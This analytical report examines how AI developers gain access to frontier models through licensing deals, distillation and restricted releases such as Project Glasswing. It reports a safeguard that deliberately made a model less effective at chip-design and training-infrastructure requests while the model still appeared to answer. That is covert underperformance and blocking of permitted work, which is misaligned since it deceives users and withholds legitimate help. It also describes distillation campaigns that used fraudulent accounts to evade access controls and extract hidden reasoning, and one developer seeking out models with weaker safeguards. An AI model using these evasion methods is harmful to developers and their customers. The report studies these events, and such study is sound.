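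The April 2026 deal followed the same pattern. Amazon reported that it had invested another $5 billion, with up to $20 billion more to come, and that Anthropic had committed to spend over $100 billion on AWS technology over ten years. AWS customers could now use Anthropic's full developer platform through their existing accounts. Amazon's access is not exclusive, however, because Claude is also available through Google's and Microsoft's clouds, according to Anthropic's announcement.

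Amazon runs Claude in its own data centres through its Bedrock service, so it may well have copies of the weights there. But hosting a model for its owner does not entitle a company to study the weights or train a new model from them. Microsoft's licence from OpenAI appears to allow far more than hosting.

Anthropic's stock-market filing shows no sign of broader rights. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) lists 33 exhibits, including financing agreements with Amazon but no licence to Anthropic's models. A licence could still exist, because companies do not have to file every commercial contract, and Anthropic blacked out large parts of the ones it did file. Amazon's shareholding gives it little leverage to demand more. Its agreement caps the stake at 12%, and Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) describes a class of non-voting stock held mainly by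 strategic business partners. Regulators have reviewed several of these partnerships, which gives both sides another reason to limit an investor's influence.

Amazon's deal with OpenAI is also about selling cloud services. AWS became the only outside cloud company to distribute Frontier, and OpenAI added $100 billion over eight years to its existing $38 billion AWS contract, The Next Web reported. OpenAI also planned to use 2 gigawatts of Amazon's Trainium AI chips. The announced terms do not include a right to OpenAI's weights or methods.

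Amazon may have wanted large customers for its chips more than it wanted such rights. It also had less bargaining power than Microsoft had in 2019, when OpenAI was a research laboratory with no product and few other ways to pay for computing power. By 2023, Anthropic could choose between Amazon and Google. Today the leading developers are among the cloud companies' biggest customers. Anthropic alone has at least $269 billion of computing contracts with Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026). A smaller developer would now find it much harder to get a licence like Microsoft's.

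### Dependence, or time to catch up

A licence like Microsoft's might make a company dependent, because the company has little reason to spend billions training a model when it already has the right to a better one. Or the licence might give the company time to learn to build its own models, by letting it sell competitive products in the meantime.

Microsoft's annual 10-K report contains support for both views. The company writes that its research and product development are "not materially dependent on any single license", but this is weak evidence because it used almost the same sentence before it invested in OpenAI. Microsoft also warns investors that its AI strategy depends in part on other companies' models, and that a change in its access to them could make its products less competitive. This warning is more specific to its current business and fits better with what is known about its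 products.

The best test so far of Microsoft's independence from OpenAI came in November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in an interview that Microsoft had all the rights it needed to continue the work if OpenAI disappeared. But Microsoft had also offered jobs to Altman and any colleagues who wanted to follow him, and nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to accept. The offer suggests that the licence alone was not enough to carry on at the frontier. Altman returned to OpenAI within days, so Microsoft's ability to continue without OpenAI's staff was never tested.

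OpenAI's announcement in October 2025 that Microsoft could "now" pursue AGI independently implies that it could not do so before. Microsoft may therefore have fallen behind partly because it had agreed not to compete, rather than because easy access to GPT models had made it complacent, so the years before the announcement do not prove that licences make companies dependent. The restriction was still a drawback of the licence, and another company negotiating similar access might face one too.

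Microsoft has since used its freedom to reduce the risk. It added Claude to Copilot in September 2025 and agreed two months later to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic. OpenAI also has reasons to stay on good terms with Microsoft. In a document for investors, it listed its reliance on Microsoft as a risk because Microsoft provides "a substantial portion of our financing and compute" (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, *OpenAI Flags Microsoft as a ‘Risk Factor’ Ahead of Potential IPO*). Microsoft recorded $24.1 billion of revenue from OpenAI in the year to June 2026, about 7% of its total.

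The licence has given Microsoft time to develop its own frontier models, but it has also made that work easier to put off, because training is expensive now and Microsoft won't lose access to OpenAI's models for six years. The earlier deadline for learning from OpenAI's methods may matter more. If the October 2025 research terms still apply, that deadline is the end of 2030 at the latest. Microsoft could then use OpenAI's released models for two more years, but it would have to develop their replacements without OpenAI's help.

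## Training a smaller model on a stronger one, with and without permission

Microsoft used distillation for its Phi models, and leading developers routinely use it to turn their own large models into the smaller, cheaper versions they sell. A smaller developer can distil a leading developer's model with permission, as Apple does with Google's, or without it, as xAI did with OpenAI's.

### How the student learns

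The developer sends the teacher a large set of prompts, such as maths problems and programming tasks, saves the answers and usually throws out the bad ones. Then it trains the student to give similar answers to the same prompts. The student has normally already learned language and many facts, often because the developer started from open weights.

Suppose the text so far is "She poured the tea into the", and only three words can come next. (A real model chooses among many thousands of tokens.) The teacher gives them probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, while the student gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A standard measure of how badly the student matches the teacher is the loss

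L = −Σ p_teacher log p_student

where the sum runs over the possible next words and the logarithm is the natural one.

| Next word | Teacher | Student | Contribution to the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| cup | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.485 |
| mug | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.241 |
| pot | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.161 |
| Total | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.887 |

The loss cannot fall to zero, because the teacher splits its probability among several possible next words. A student that matched the teacher exactly would still have a loss of 0.802, so this student can lower its loss by at most 0.085. The student computes a raw score for each word and turns the scores into probabilities. Training adjusts each score by the teacher's probability minus the student's, which raises the score for "cup" by 0.2 and lowers the scores for "mug" and "pot" by 0.1 each. A full step of that size would move the student's probabilities to about 0.57, 0.26 and 0.17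 and cut the loss to 0.838. Training repeats this at millions or billions of places in the text.

A developer that receives only text gets less information from each example. If the teacher wrote "cup", the student trains as though the teacher had been certain of it, and the pushes are +0.5, −0.3 and −0.2. One time in ten the teacher writes "pot", and the student is pushed hard towards "pot" and away from "cup". Over many samples these pushes average out to the same +0.2, −0.1 and −0.1. The student can therefore learn the same thing from sampled text, but it needs more examples because the individual pushes are so noisy.

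### What the weights and the reasoning add

A developer that holds the teacher's weights can get the probability of every possible next word in any text, including text the student wrote. A student that trains only on its teacher's work never learns what to do after making one of its own mistakes. To address this, the developer can have the student attempt a problem and the teacher score every word of the attempt, which is called on-policy distillation. Few commercial APIs would allow this.

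Alibaba, which owned both the teacher and student models, measured the benefit in its May 2025 technical report on Qwen3. A student with 8 billion weights scored 55.0% on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition maths problems, after learning from its teachers' saved outputs. Further training by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, raised the score to 67.6% and took 17,920 hours of chip time. On-policy distillation, which uses the teacher's probabilities, instead raised it from 55.0% to 74.4% in 1,800 hours, about a tenth of the time.

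A developer with access to a model's weights can also shrink that model instead of training a small one from scratch. Nvidia reported in 2024 that it had cut parts out of a 15-billion-weight model and used distillation to recover lost performance. The smaller models needed up to 40 times less training text than they would have needed from scratch.

A student model can also learn a great deal from the teacher's reasoning, which many current models write out at length before they answer. The final answer to a competition problem may be a single number, which teaches the student almost nothing about how to solve the next one, while the reasoning contains every step. Leading developers therefore often hide the reasoning from customers or show only a summary.

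### How much capability transfers

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, ran one of the clearest experiments in training smaller models on a stronger one. In January 2025 it released R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion weights, and fine-tuned several smaller open-weight models on about 800,000 examples, roughly 600,000 of which were reasoning problems that R1 had worked through. It did not use reinforcement learning on these smaller models. For comparison, DeepSeek also trained a 32-billion-weight model by reinforcement learning without a teacher model.

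| Model | Competition maths (AIME 2024) | Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | Programming (LiveCodeBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 79.8% | 71.5% | 65.9% |
| Student, 32 billion weights | 72.6% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| Student, 7 billion weights | 55.5% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
| Student, 1.5 billion weights | 28.9% | 33.8% | 16.9% |
| No teacher, 32 billion weights | 47.0% | 55.0% | 40.2% |

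The largest student in the table scored about 90% as high as R1 in each subject with about a twentieth as many weights, and it easily beat the model of the same size that had no teacher. The smallest student did badly, with a science score not far above the 25% expected from guessing on a four-option test.

A student may need very few examples. In the s1 project, also from January 2025, researchers led from Stanford fine-tuned a 32-billion-weight Qwen model on just 1,000 questions, with reasoning and answers from a Gemini model. They had chosen these as the best of 59,000 examples. The training took 26 minutes on 16 chips. The student had solved 8 of the 30 AIME problems before training and solved 15 afterward, or 17 when the researchers made it reason for longer. Its teacher solved 18. A version trained on all 59,000 examples solved only 16. The researchers' explanation was that the Qwen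 model had already learned to reason during its original training, and that it learned from the examples to use that ability. If so, a developer with a poor base model should expect a much smaller gain.

Apple researchers studied when distillation is worth doing in a February 2025 paper on distillation scaling laws, using models of up to 12.6 billion weights. They found that a stronger teacher can produce a worse student if the gap between the two is too wide, and that a company that would have to train a teacher to make only one student does better to train the student without distillation. Distillation is worthwhile when the teacher already exists, as it does for any company that uses a leader's model as the teacher.

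Preference ratings alone are weak evidence that a capability has transferred. In 2023, Berkeley researchers fine-tuned open models on ChatGPT's answers, and human raters liked the imitations about as much as the original. Targeted tests showed that the imitations had copied ChatGPT's confident style but little of its factual knowledge. The later experiments used better base models and much better data, so their gains on maths and code are real.

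All these models are now old, and most of the tests use short problems with checkable answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that in the company's own, more recent research, distillation significantly improved students at coding, logical reasoning and agentic tasks, in which a model uses tools over many steps. It also reports that a student can gain dangerous biological or cyber capabilities from exchanges that contain little about either subject. Anthropic published no scores and has a commercial interest in the conclusion, but the result fits the s1 explanation, since a student that learns to reason better can apply that skill to whatever it already knows.

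### Apple and Google

Apple's agreement with Google is the best-known case of distillation with permission. The two companies have confirmed little about its terms. In a joint statement on 12 January 2026, they announced a multi-year collaboration under which Apple's next models would be "based on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology" (Google, 2026). Apple said Google's technology was the most capable foundation for those models. Apple's AI features would continue to run on its devices and on Private Cloud Compute, its system for processing requests on servers without storing users' data.

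According to The Express Tribune's *Apple partners with Google to power AI Siri using Gemini models*, Apple declined to disclose the financial terms, and the usual figure of around $1 billion a year comes from earlier press reports. If that figure is right, Apple pays a small fraction of what it costs to stay at the frontier.

The fullest account of Apple's rights also comes from the press. Before Apple's developer conference in June, The Information reported that Apple had "complete access" to Gemini in its own data centres and could use it to produce smaller models, including ones that run on a phone. Its source was one unnamed person with direct knowledge of the arrangement. The Decoder's *Apple gets full Gemini access and uses distillation*, which summarises the report, adds that the smaller models are trained on Gemini's reasoning as well as its answers. It also reports that Gemini does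 not always suit Apple's plans for Siri, because Google built it for chatbots and business software.

If Apple runs Gemini in its own data centres, it has the weights there in some form and could technically use on-policy distillation or any other method that needs them. But neither company has said whether Apple's engineers can examine the weights or can only run a sealed copy and save its outputs. It is also not publicly known whether Apple gets each new Gemini model, or whether it may keep using any models it distils from Gemini after the agreement ends.

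In June, Apple presented a third generation of five models and confirmed the distillation. Amar Subramanya, its vice president of AI, said Apple had trained four of them on proprietary data with reinforcement learning and "refined" them "using outputs from Gemini frontier models", as MacDailyNews' *New Apple Foundation Models contain ‘none’ of Google’s Gemini Assistant* (2026) quotes him. Two of the four run on Apple devices and two on Apple's servers.

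His description left out the fifth and strongest model, AFM 3 Cloud Pro, which handles complex reasoning and tasks that use other software. It runs on Nvidia chips in Google's cloud. *Apple Downplays Concerns Using Google AI Models Will Undermine Privacy* (Welch, 2026) reports that Subramanya called its quality "similar" to that of Google's frontier models. Craig Federighi, Apple's software chief, said at the same event, "We use none of the models that Google deploys to its customers." That would be true whether Cloud Pro is entirely Apple's work or a version of Gemini that Google supplies only to Apple. AppleInsider's *Apple's new Foundation Models don't contain a drop of Gemini* describes the whole family as entirely Apple's work, with more confidence than Apple's statements support.

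In its technical account, Apple describes the five models as "custom-built in collaboration with Google" but never mentions Gemini or distillation. It lists synthetic data among its training materials, which presumably includes Gemini's outputs. It also says that all the models "shared a common initial foundation" before they specialised, but doesn't say who trained it.

The new models are better than Apple's old ones. Apple's graders preferred the main server model, AFM 3 Cloud, to its 2025 predecessor on 64.7% of text prompts and the predecessor on 8.7%. For the smaller phone model, the split was 45.6% to 23.3%. Apple reports that overall satisfaction with text answers was roughly 10% higher for Cloud Pro than for AFM 3 Cloud. But Apple also changed the architecture and scaled up its training, so these figures do not show how much of the gain came from Gemini. They are also preference ratings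 that compare Apple's models only with each other. When *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices* covered the release, Apple had not yet published any standard benchmark results that would show how close its models come to Gemini.

### Copying without permission

Musk's testimony, which OpenAI cited when it tried to cut off Cursor, is the clearest admission of unauthorised distillation by a US developer. In late April 2026, during his lawsuit against OpenAI, he conceded that xAI had to some extent distilled OpenAI's models, according to Semafor's *Elon Musk admits xAI distilled OpenAI models* (2026). TechRound, citing the New York Times and Reuters, quotes him as saying "partly" and reports his defence that AI companies generally distil one another and that it is "standard practice to use other AIs to validate your AI".

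Checking a model against a rival's answers differs from training on them and is probably much more common. Musk did not say how much of OpenAI's output xAI used, or for which Grok models. His testimony therefore doesn't show how much distillation helped xAI, which also had enormous computing power.

According to Just Security, OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives in February 2026 that employees of the Chinese developer DeepSeek had got around its access restrictions and systematically collected its models' outputs. The same month, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so these companies could not have opened legitimate accounts and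 broken the terms later.

In June, Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude between April and June, according to *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026). By September, Anthropic was accusing seven companies, and its counts were much higher. It gave no count for the seventh, SenseTime, which had bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude.

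| Developer | Exchanges with Claude, as Anthropic counted them in February | As Anthropic counted them in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not accused | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No new count |
| Z.ai | Not accused | Over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
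| Xiaomi | Not accused | Over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |

These are counts of requests, many of which were not training examples. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and returned its answers as if their own models had written them. Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests this way in ten days. Z.ai used Claude largely to clean up data it had already collected, and Alibaba used it to help build its training systems. Some of this use is closer to stolen API access than to distillation.

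Even so, the volumes far exceed what a student model needs. DeepSeek trained its R1 student models on 800,000 examples, and Alibaba's count is almost 190 times that. If Anthropic's attributions are right, a shortage of examples would not have limited these companies.

It is harder for outsiders to judge whether the attributions are right. Anthropic says it traced accounts through technical data about the requests, in some cases to named researchers, and that other companies saw the same actors on their own services. It has not published the underlying records. On 30 September, OpenAI accused people linked to Moonshot of trying to extract its models' hidden reasoning. Downing (2026), in *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*, puts the total at 16,000 extraction requests across 4,000 accounts. But Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass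 used in distillation attack*, points out that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for the link to Moonshot.

The US government has gone further than the companies by accusing Moonshot of illicitly training its new Kimi K3 model on Anthropic's Claude Fable. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office, made the accusation in July, according to Nextgov's *White House accuses Chinese AI developer of IP theft* (2026). Around the same time, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was too early to tell whether K3 had used OpenAI's outputs, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*. A September advisory from US agencies repeated the Fable claim, according to Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026). But in its own account that month, Anthropic said most of Moonshot's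 relayed requests went to its Opus models, and it described an attempt on Fable only by Z.ai. The agencies may know more than Anthropic chose to publish.

The same advisory accused DeepSeek of using distillation since late 2024 to make training data for R1. DeepSeek had already denied a similar claim when *Nature* published the R1 paper in September 2025. It told reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning from OpenAI's models, although its base model had trained on web pages that included AI-written text.

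China's commerce ministry responded for the industry as a whole. In a statement translated in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, it said the accusations had no evidence or legal basis. It also said that some Chinese models appear very soon after the American ones they supposedly copy, and that many US companies have distilled Chinese models. In *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), Tian Feng, formerly of a SenseTime research institute, called the claims against Alibaba an attempt to "kick away the ladder". The accused companies have mostly said less. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded when TechInformed covered the February claims in *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*.

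The argument about timing is weaker than it looks, because fine-tuning on a teacher's answers can be quick. Anthropic reports that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its requests to it within 24 hours. The charge of a double standard is stronger. Musk's testimony supports the claim that distillation is common in the US, and Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle with authors over pirated copies of their books. Fortune (2026) describes the dispute as part of a long debate over where fraud ends and normal practice begins. Using fake accounts and stolen payment cards is fraud whether or not distillation is acceptable, but that doesn't settle whether training on answers a customer has honestly paid for is wrong or just a breach of contract. A Chinese compliance specialist told Caixin Global that neither US nor Chinese law clearly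 defines distillation, and this is why American companies have lobbied governments instead of suing.

### How leaders defend their models

To detect unauthorised training on their models' outputs, frontier developers look for groups of accounts that behave alike and for large volumes of repetitive requests aimed at one skill. They share what they find with other developers and cloud companies, ask customers they suspect to prove their identity, and ban those who cannot. They also hide or summarise their models' reasoning, which makes the answers less useful for training another model.

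Each defence has drawbacks. Identity checks annoy honest customers, and hiding a model's reasoning also hides it from those who would like to read it. Banning accounts achieves little if the distiller has thousands more. When Anthropic closed one set of Alibaba's accounts, Alibaba quickly moved to another. Defences can also push a distiller towards other models. According to Anthropic, Z.ai gave up trying to copy Fable's cyber skills because the safeguards spoiled the results, then turned to an older Claude model and to the best model from another leading US developer, whose safeguards it thought were weaker.

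A licensed distiller such as Apple doesn't have to disguise its requests or guess at hidden reasoning, and it can presumably ask its supplier for help. A smaller developer with permission should therefore be able to train a better model from the same teacher model than one without it.

### Whether a student can pass its teacher

A student trained only to imitate its teacher learns to match it. In the tea example, the loss is lowest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's, so a student that became better than its teacher at choosing words would have a higher loss. Developers can remove this limit by combining imitation with other methods.

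A developer can train its student on work that is more reliable than the teacher's usual output by selecting only the teacher's correct attempts. If a teacher solves a certain kind of problem 60% of the time and the developer collects eight attempts at each problem, the chance that at least one is correct is 1 − 0.4⁸, or more than 99.9%. Selection requires a way to check answers, which exists for much of maths and programming but not for legal advice or choosing a research topic. It also doesn't help with problems the teacher can never solve.

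A developer can also combine several teachers, or continue with reinforcement learning after the imitation stops. In February 2025 a Berkeley team took DeepSeek's smallest R1 student and trained it further with reinforcement learning. Its AIME score rose from about 29% to 43%, ahead of OpenAI's much larger o1-preview but still far below R1, its teacher. Further training can take a student past its teacher if the student has the capacity. OpenAI showed in 2023 that a strong model can learn from a weak one, when it trained GPT-4 on labels from a model at the level of GPT-2 and got performance close to GPT-3.5's on language tasks. But GPT-4 was already the stronger model, whereas a smaller developer starts with the weaker one. To overtake its teacher, it would need the large base model and the reinforcement learning that it was hoping to avoid paying for.

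Distillation may still make overtaking cheaper by bringing a follower close to the frontier before it starts spending heavily on its own research. So far, no developer is known to have overtaken a leader this way. Moonshot, which is accused of copying from both Anthropic and OpenAI, wrote that Kimi K3's overall performance "still trails" Claude Fable 5 and GPT 5.6 Sol, as quoted by CyberScoop. K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, so Moonshot must also have done a great deal of expensive training that distillation could not replace.

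ByteDance's founder reportedly barred researchers from distilling rivals' models in 2023 and accepted that progress would be slower (Stan, 2026, *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*). That suggests people inside the industry think distillation saves meaningful time. ByteDance is only a rough comparison for Moonshot, though, because it is also far richer.

The follower also lags because distillation takes time. Suppose a leader releases a model every six months and a follower needs three months to collect answers and train on them (both numbers are invented). Even if every student matched its teacher, the follower's best model would always equal one that the leader had released three to nine months earlier. The leader's unreleased models would be further ahead still, and a distiller cannot copy a model it cannot query. Anthropic reports no attempts to distil Mythos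 5 or Mythos Preview, which it never opened to the public.

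## Restricted release to approved partners

Distillers could not query Mythos Preview because Anthropic supplied it only to organisations it had approved. A smaller developer that wins approval in a restricted release like this can use a model its competitors cannot buy. Leading developers have mostly used restricted release for models that are very good at finding software security flaws, because attackers could use the same skill to break into systems.

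### Project Glasswing

According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers by itself, and the company decided not to release it generally. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave the model to organisations that would use it to find and repair flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven partners: the technology companies Google, Microsoft, Apple and Amazon Web Services; the hardware makers Nvidia, Broadcom and Cisco; the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use, after which participants would pay $25 per million tokens read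 and $125 per million written. IBM joined in May, and in early June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries.

Later that month Anthropic gave Glasswing partners Mythos 5 and put Fable 5 on general sale. Until then, partners could use a stronger model than the public could buy. Now both groups had the same model, but the partners' version had fewer of the safeguards that block risky requests about cybersecurity and biology. Outside those subjects the difference is small. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports scores of 75.3% for Mythos 5.2 and 74.6% for Fable 5.2 on a test of scientific research tasks. A smaller developer that wants help with ordinary programming therefore gains almost nothing from approval.

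Access has since widened, with one interruption. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reports that a US government order in June about foreign users led Anthropic to suspend both models for everyone, which frustrated security and technology customers. Anthropic later restored Mythos 5 to some US organisations with the government's approval. In October it began taking applications for the Mythos models through its Cyber Verification Program and moved Glasswing's members to the programme's top tier. The current version, Mythos 5.2, costs $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written, less than a third of the price of Mythos Preview.

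### How approval works

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three tiers, which remove more of the safeguards as the checks on applicants get stricter.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming reported flaws | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
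| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Maximum number of users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Target time for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

An individual has to show government photo identification and may have to take a live selfie. A company gives its registration details and attests that it has certain protections, such as multi-factor login. For Red Team Access, it must also run background checks on staff, control their devices and provide proof that it does red-team work, such as professional certificates or a redacted test report. Anthropic works with the US government to review every application for Specialized Access.

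Members may use the models on their own code and systems, but they need separate approval to do security work for customers. They cannot yet put the models into a product whose customers write their own prompts. Anthropic bans some uses in every tier, including extortion, election interference and denial-of-service attacks.

Anthropic's 30-day retention of user data also applies here, except for organisations with an exemption, and people may review conversations that its automated systems flag. This is a drawback for an AI developer without an exemption, because a competitor holds any source code the developer submitted and a list of flaws it may not have repaired.

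Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. If a company exceeds its tier's user limit in Anthropic's developer console, every workspace there also loses access until the company is back within the limit.

Companies outside the programme can still get some of the model's results. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that business customers can have Mythos 5 scan their code, list flaws and suggest patches. These customers never write prompts for the model, so they have much less opportunity to use it for attacks.

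### What approved AI developers may do

Several Glasswing partners are AI developers. Google is a leading one, while Amazon, Apple, Microsoft, Nvidia and IBM train language models that are well behind the frontier. Anthropic has not named most of the organisations it admitted, so there may be other developers among them.

The terms for Mythos Preview restricted its use to cybersecurity, so partners could not use it for AI research. Microsoft, for example, could use the model to look for flaws in the servers that hold Microsoft's own model weights, but not to design a better training run. Glasswing could therefore make a smaller developer's systems safer without bringing its models closer to the frontier.

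When Fable 5 came out, Anthropic said it would block requests that could speed up the development of frontier models, such as work on AI chip design or on systems that spread a training run across many machines. It said it was worried about accelerating developers whose safeguards might be weaker than its own. The Cyber Verification Program changes only the cybersecurity safeguards, so its members presumably face the same block. That would matter to Nvidia, Google, Amazon and Broadcom, which all design AI chips.

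At first, users could not tell when this safeguard was active. Fortune (2026) reported that the model still answered, but Anthropic deliberately made it less effective at the task. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. After an outcry, it apologised and made the restriction visible. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed the change but thought Anthropic should drop such refusals altogether. The restriction serves both Anthropic's stated safety aim and its business interests, and the two motives are hard to separate.

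### OpenAI's trusted users

OpenAI also restricts its most permissive security models. In February 2026 it rated GPT-5.3-Codex as its first model with high cybersecurity capability, according to Fortune (2026). By May, according to Claw Times, its Trusted Access for Cyber programme had three levels. Ordinary users got GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards, and verified defenders got the same model with safeguards better suited to their work. A small group responsible for critical infrastructure got GPT-5.5-Cyber, which would also help with penetration testing and controlled exploit testing.

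The GPT-5.6 preview that summer differed in covering a family of general-purpose models, including one for everyday work. OpenAI said it was starting with a small group of trusted partners at the US government's request and had told the government who they were. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* says that the government selected the users. However, OpenAI said in its rules that it contacted the chosen organisations directly, which suggests the company had a larger role.

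The preview had no application process or waiting list. Participants had to be organisations that already had an OpenAI account representative, which ruled out individuals and probably most young startups. A selected AI developer could presumably have used GPT-5.6 for much of its ordinary engineering, subject to OpenAI's usual ban on building competing models. Any head start would have been short, because the preview ended when OpenAI released the models generally, as Notebookcheck reports.

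### What access did for the partners

Glasswing offered an unusual chance to measure how a better model affects the companies that have it, because software flaws leave a public record. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, November 2026) used all 176,384 flaws that the main international list published between January 2024 and October 2026, plus 720 that appeared only in a Chinese database. It compared 13 firms that had access (the eleven partners, IBM and Anthropic) with 267 Chinese firms, which could not join because Anthropic had barred them from all its models since September 2025.

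For each firm and month, Mosk counted the flaws published in the firm's products and estimated

log(1 + N) = firm effect + month effect + β × access + error

where N is the number of flaws, and "access" is 1 in months when the firm officially had the model and 0 otherwise. The firm effect allows for some firms always disclosing more than others, and the month effect for changes that affect every firm. What remains, β, measures how much faster disclosures grew at firms with access. Mosk's main estimate was 0.784. Since e^0.784 is about 2.2, firms with access more than doubled their disclosures relative to the Chinese firms within six months. This was about 36 extra flaws per firm each month, on top of an earlier average of 29. Disclosures of high-impact flaws rose about two and a half times.

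| Comparison | Period | Change in disclosures at firms with access |
|---|---|---|
| 267 Chinese firms | October 2025 to September 2026 | +120% |
| The same, allowing firms with access their own growth trend | January 2024 to September 2026 | +99% |
| 27 well-known Chinese technology firms | October 2025 to September 2026 | about +90% |
| 26 large non-Chinese firms | October 2025 to May 2026 | +40% |
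| 267 Chinese firms, with a pretend launch in April 2025 | October 2024 to September 2025 | −3%, not significant |

The increase relative to large non-Chinese firms is 40%, much smaller than the increase relative to the Chinese firms, and it is significant only at the 10% level on the study's standard test. It covers only two months of access, because some of the non-Chinese firms may have joined Glasswing in June. The shorter period could explain much of the difference, since the increases relative to the Chinese firms were only about 27% and 68% in the first two months.

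The longer period may partly measure the value of US models in general, because from June onwards American companies could also buy newer public models that Chinese firms could not. Still, Mythos very probably had a large effect. The average firm with access published 32 flaws a month that its own staff had found, up from about 4. The typical delay between registering a flaw and publishing it fell from 75 days to 22, which suggests that the firms were not just clearing a backlog. They repaired reported flaws as quickly as before.

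Mosk also followed 7,237 outside researchers, who search other companies' software for flaws and often earn a bounty for each one. They did not have Mythos and were now competing with company teams that did. The study shows that some experienced researchers moved to other companies' software. After the launch, a researcher who had previously worked only on Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there, relative to researchers who had not worked on it, and about two and a half times as many in other non-Chinese companies' code. Researchers were no more likely to stop altogether. Some of the decline may have begun before Glasswing, and the total number of outside reports to Glasswing firms roughly tripled, mostly because of people who had no recorded finds in 2024.

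The effect on attacks is less clear. Relative to Chinese firms, the share of Glasswing firms' flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by about two thirds, from 1.4%. But the number of exploited flaws did not change relative to the large non-Chinese firms. The share fell because the Glasswing firms disclosed many more flaws that attackers were not using. Because attacks are rare, the data can rule out a doubling but not a moderate rise or fall.

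The study has other limits. Only 13 firms had access, and Anthropic chose them. They are much larger than most of the Chinese firms and disclose flaws under different rules. Mosk could count only published flaws. The partners reportedly found more than 10,000 serious flaws within a month, while the study's estimate implies about 470 extra disclosures a month, so the estimate may greatly understate how many flaws the model found. The study also cannot show whether users installed the repairs.

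### The dispute over who is selected

Anthropic's main argument for restriction is that it gave defenders time to repair flaws before attackers got similar models. In *Claude Mythos*, Mowshowitz supports the decision, arguing that a general release would have given attackers a way into essentially all the world's software. Mosk's results support the claim that defenders used the time well, but do not yet show that they prevented attacks. Finding flaws is also useful only if someone repairs them, and Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that checking, reporting and patching flaws had become the bottleneck.

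The Machine Herald (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, dismissed Anthropic's approach as "fear-based marketing". OpenAI's own restricted releases weaken his criticism. According to AppSec Santa (2026), OpenAI limited its GPT-5.4-Cyber model to verified defenders on 30 April and began offering GPT-5.5-Cyber to a small vetted group a week later. OpenAI has objected more consistently to government control over access. Engadget's *OpenAI launches a limited preview of GPT-5.6* quotes the company as saying that such a process should not become "the long-term default".

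A more serious objection is that a leading developer can favour some companies over their competitors. In *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, the think tank IAPS describes Glasswing as limiting Mythos to a few major technology companies, although it also considers the model a national security risk. The partners include CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which sell security products, so a startup competing with them had to use a weaker model for months. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia are also partners, and all four are investors in Anthropic. But a developer that wanted only to protect the public might well have chosen similar partners, because these companies make software that much of the world depends on, and startups benefit when they repair it. For most of the organisations added in June, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

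The complaint about startups is weaker now that even individuals can apply and expect a decision on the lowest tier in two days. Chinese and Russian firms are still excluded. Mosk compares this to an export control set by a private company, and warns that the security of a country's software may come to depend on its access to foreign models. Anthropic had already barred these firms from its other models before Glasswing, but the programme made their exclusion a greater disadvantage.

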